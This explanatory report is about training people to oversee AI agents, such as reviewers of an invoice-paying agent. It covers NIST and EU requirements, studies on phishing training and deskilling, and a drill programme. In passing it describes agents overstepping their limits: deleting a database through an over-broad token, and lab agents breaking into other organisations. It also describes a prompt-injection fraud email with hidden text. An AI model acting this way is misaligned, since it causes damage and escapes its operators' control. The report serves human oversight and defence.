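Security analysts need to practise disagreeing with the AI. Analysts at the university SOC never challenged a benign verdict. A trainer could take 20 closed cases with well-established outcomes, switch the AI's verdict in five, and count how many of the switched verdicts the analyst accepts. The trainer first has to remove any later notes that would give away the answer.

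The engineer's test can copy the PocketOS case. The trainer gives a test agent a token that seems to cover only web addresses but also allows deletions, and asks the engineer to list what the agent could do. The engineer should find the problem by checking the token's actual permissions rather than relying on its label.

Managers need enough statistics to interpret a good result correctly. If a report shows no misses in 30 tests, the true miss rate could still be about 10%, so a manager who concludes that reviewers catch everything has failed the exercise. In a small company, someone who is both engineer and manager should take both the engineer's and the manager's tests, but somebody else has to write them.

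### What AI researchers and security staff each lack

NIST's account of the April 2025 workshop does not specify what knowledge AI researchers and security professionals each lack, but the incidents of 2026 suggest an answer.

AI researchers know why a model's answers vary and how further training changes its behaviour, but they may have less experience with credentials, network isolation and attackers who adapt. The laboratories whose agents broke into other organisations employed many people who understood the models, yet their test environments had gaps.

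Security staff know how to close such gaps, but may expect an agent to behave like conventional software. They might repeat an attack once after a fix, see it fail and close the case. They might also trust the agent's explanation of an error as they would a log entry. These are generalisations, and plenty of people understand both security and agents.

The two groups can also use the same word differently. To a security engineer, a vulnerability is fixed when an attacker can no longer exploit it. A model developer might call prompt injection fixed when the attack success rate has fallen from 5% to 0.5%. Workshop participants asked for a common taxonomy, which would help with such misunderstandings.

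A joint exercise could use the PocketOS deletion. The security engineer traces how a token for managing web addresses came to allow an agent to delete a database. The AI specialist explains why a written rule did not block the deletion call, and why the agent's later confession is weak evidence. Each then explains the other's part to the accounts clerk. If the clerk can't follow, the specialists probably don't understand each other's parts well enough.

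The clerk also knows things neither specialist does, such as which suppliers often change their invoice layouts and which never do. Workshop participants wanted multidisciplinary teams that included legal and procurement staff. For an agent that pays invoices, such a team should include someone from accounts.

### What NIST and EU law ask for

The Cyber AI Profile covers training in two subcategories. PR.AT-01 concerns all personnel, and Megas and colleagues give it the highest priority in all three focus areas. They want people trained well enough to work with the results of AI systems, and they expect organisations to update and repeat the training frequently. In the Secure focus area, the topics are model limitations, adversarial input and concept drift, a gradual change in the data a system encounters that makes the system less accurate. The advice in the Defend focus area is closer to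 oversight, and says that organisations should train analysts to monitor agents and to spot invented, biased or manipulated output before acting on it.

PR.AT-02, which covers specialised roles, has the highest priority under Defend and Thwart but middle priority under Secure. The topics under Defend include prompt injection and AI forensics, and AI-generated attack simulations appear as a way to practise. Neither subcategory mentions a clerk who approves an agent's payments. The clerk's employer could reasonably apply the advice for analysts, since the clerk also has to evaluate an AI system's output before acting on it.

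Both subcategories refer to AT-3, the control on role-based training in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Under AT-3, an organisation trains people in the roles it has chosen before they get access or start their duties, then at regular intervals and when the system changes. It also updates the training with lessons from security incidents. An optional enhancement, AT-3(3), adds practical exercises. For the invoice company, the rule about system changes matters most, because a new tool for the agent may bring a kind of request the clerk has never seen.

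The NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, another NIST publication, is a catalogue of about 2,200 tasks, areas of knowledge and skills that employers can use to describe jobs and plan training. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) filled in its AI Security competency area, which covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, with 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. Because most of the statements describe knowledge, an employer who plans training by working down the list could end up with a series of lectures.

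A competency area also differs from a work role, the framework's term for a job description. NIST has said that AI may require changes to work roles or new ones. Its *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added a role for managing supply chain risk but none for overseeing AI, so an operator has to write its own description of what an agent's reviewer does.

Demand for this work seems to be growing. In an ISC2 survey presented at a NICE webinar in July 2026 (NIST, 2026), 65% of respondents said they had spent more time over the past year deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% said the same of checking AI output. These figures are self-reported, and ISC2, which certifies cybersecurity professionals, has an interest in demand for training.

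Training on AI is a legal duty in the European Union, but lawmakers have softened it. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Under the new article, which has applied since 27 July 2026, the duty "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy".

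The lawmakers' stated reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

The duty extends beyond high-risk systems, so it would cover the invoice agent if the company used it in the EU. Organisations must still consider people's knowledge and experience and the context in which they use the system. This wording favours training by role over a single video for everyone. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses to keep records of the measures they take. Such records may satisfy a regulator, but attendance lists do not show that anyone can recognise a harmful request.

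The Act sets a stricter standard for high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus did not amend that article, but the EU has postponed this requirement along with other high-risk duties.

### Whether training works

None of these documents offers evidence that training makes people better at stopping harmful actions. The most relevant large trial tested phishing training, in which organisations have long sent employees imitation attacks and trained those who fall for them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports discouraging results from more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California.

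Over eight months in 2023, the employees received imitation phishing emails about once a month. The organisation had randomly assigned each of them to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

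On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of employees clicked on a fake password reset, compared with about 31% on a fake notice about vacation policy. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently people had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to click.

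Part of the explanation is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The training also reached few people each month, since only those who clicked on an email saw a training page.

In the interactive groups, people who had completed a session were about 19% less likely to fail later than those who had not. This comparison is weaker than the main one because employees chose whether to finish. Ho and colleagues note that completing a static page brought no such benefit, which they take as some evidence that the interactive content taught people something. However, answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so the people who finished the interactive sessions may already have been more careful.

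The invoice company's seeded tests resemble imitation phishing, so they may have the same weakness as the training in the trial. If a clerk who misses a test sees a page of advice and closes it after seven seconds, the test will still measure the catch rate but probably won't improve it much. The company can avoid this by discussing results with clerks in person during paid time, including results from tests they passed.

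There are also reasons to expect better results from reviewers than from the hospital staff. Nurses and administrators read email to get other work done, whereas the clerk's job is to judge requests. The clerk can also follow a procedure of phoning the supplier, which works even if the clerk notices nothing suspicious. Training someone to make that call every time is a more modest aim than training them to recognise deception.

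Laboratory experiments on automation bias give mixed support for training. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues tested individuals and two-person crews in a simulated flight task. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong advice from an automated aid, but no better at noticing events the aid had failed to report. Crews did no better than individuals. At the invoice company, a warning about automation bias might therefore help the clerk question a wrong recommendation, but would help less in catching a fraud the software had not flagged.

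Letting trainees see an automated aid fail may work better than warning them that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although some still followed wrong advice. *Looks Fine to Me* also found that visible failures could prompt people to look more closely, but the effect did not always last. Practice should therefore include cases where the agent or the matching software is wrong, both in the initial course and afterward.

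No published trial seems to compare trained and untrained supervisors of AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that studies of real settings are only beginning. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compares people who did and did not receive an intervention before working with an AI system. It concludes that giving meaningful help to people who judge an AI's answers is far from simple.

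A large operator could produce some of the missing evidence itself. With 40 reviewers, for example, it could train 20 of them, chosen at random, in the first month, give all 40 the same ten seeded tests in the second, and train the rest in the third. If the untrained group caught 70% and the trained group 85%, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Without an untrained group, the operator could mistake easier tests for better reviewers. Similarly, a hospital that switched its simulated phishing emails from vacation notices to password resets would see its click rate fall sharply even if staff were no better at spotting phishing.

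### Losing skill while watching

Training can also wear off. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they lasted only a month. Reviewers also lose the work that taught them what a normal invoice looks like, because an agent now does it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and add that newcomers may never acquire the skill. A clerk hired next year might approve thousands of payments without ever having matched an invoice to an order by hand.

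Medicine offers some evidence that skill can decline quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

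The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors. The fall of six percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised and involved different patients in different months, so a heavier workload or some other change could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline continues or reverses. Finding a growth on a moving image is a different skill from judging a payment, and the doctors were still carrying out the examinations themselves. The study makes loss of skill a serious possibility for reviewers, but it cannot show how fast that would happen.

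Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their professional skills. At the invoice company, the clerk could spend an hour a week processing ten invoices from start to finish before seeing the agent's results. This keeps the skill in use, and any disagreement with the agent points to a mistake by one of them. Working first also avoids anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen.

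The company should preserve the skills its staff need to judge the agent's work or to do it themselves for a day, such as checking a contract, questioning a supplier and entering a payment. Some skills, such as adding up a column of figures by hand, are not worth an hour of practice a week because few people would miss them.

### A programme for the invoice agent's reviewers

Suppose three people approve the agent's actions: the clerk, a colleague who gives second approvals, and a deputy. All figures in this programme are illustrative.

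| Part | Content | Time per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | How the agent works, the bank details fraud step by step, the approval screen and the right to refuse | 3 hours |
| Practice | 30 realistic requests, with feedback after each | 2 hours |
| Entry test | 60 requests, 20 of them harmful, with feedback at the end | 4 hours, over several days |
| Seeded tests at work | One or two a week, with a short conversation the same day | About 10 minutes a week |
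| Stopping drill | Stop the agent, hold its payments and do the day's work by hand | Half a day, twice a year |

**Initial instruction.** The trainer shows the email from the bank details fraud as it appears in a normal mail program, then reveals the hidden text. Next, the reviewers go through an approval request and say where each piece of information comes from. By the end, they should know that the green "matches purchase order" label does not show who owns the bank account. The manager attends for ten minutes to confirm that nobody will be penalized for delaying a payment in good faith.

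Reviewers practice on 30 requests in a test copy of the system, using the real approval screen, while a colleague plays the supplier on the phone. They write down each decision and the evidence for it before seeing the answer. Half of the requests are harmful, so that reviewers see many kinds of fraud in two hours. Some of these should look normal until the reviewer phones the supplier. Some of the harmless requests should look odd, so that reviewers don't learn to reject everything unusual.

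To pass the entry test, a reviewer must catch at least 18 of the 20 harmful requests, wrongly reject no more than two of the 40 harmless ones, and phone the supplier about every change of bank details. Someone whose true catch rate is 95% has about a 92% chance of catching 18 or more, compared with about 4% for someone whose rate is 70%. Reviewers approve real requests only after passing. A pass is only a minimum, because harmful requests are far rarer at work than in the test.

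The company draws the tests it seeds into reviewers' work at random from a pool of mixed difficulty, so that a run of easy ones does not look like progress. After each test, a colleague and the reviewer spend a few minutes discussing what evidence was available and which check would have shown the right decision. The company adds new tricks to the pool as it learns about them from suppliers, its bank or its own near-misses.

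In the stopping drill, an agent in the test copy starts editing the records of dummy suppliers. The reviewer on duty has to notice, stop the agent, ask the bank to hold its payments and call the person responsible. The trainer records how long each step takes and whether the agent's last call actually failed. The team then processes invoices without the agent for the rest of the half-day to test whether they still can. One of the two drills should be held while the clerk is on holiday, because the deputy has had the least practice.

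The company also has to decide in advance what it will do when results fall short. Otherwise, a manager with a backlog of invoices will be tempted to excuse each miss.

| Result | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A reviewer misses one test | Discusses it the same day and repeats a similar test within two weeks |
| A reviewer misses two tests in a row | Gives that kind of request to someone else until the reviewer passes a new practice set |
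| Two of the three reviewers miss the same test | Checks the screen, the workload and the procedure before retraining anyone |
| A reviewer approves a change of bank details without a phone call | Removes the agent's permission to make such changes until all three reviewers pass a new test on them |
| The team misses more than two of its last 20 tests | Lowers the agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $5,000 until it misses no more than two of the next 20 |

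The last two rules restrict the agent as well as requiring reviewers to retrain, because retraining takes time and may not work. While the agent has no permission to change bank details, employees enter the two daily changes themselves, and each change still needs a phone call and a second approval. The team will need ten weeks to complete the next 20 tests at two a week, so the lower payment limit will cause real inconvenience. A manager may restore the higher limit sooner, but must record the measured catch rate, the extra loss the company could suffer and the reason for not waiting.
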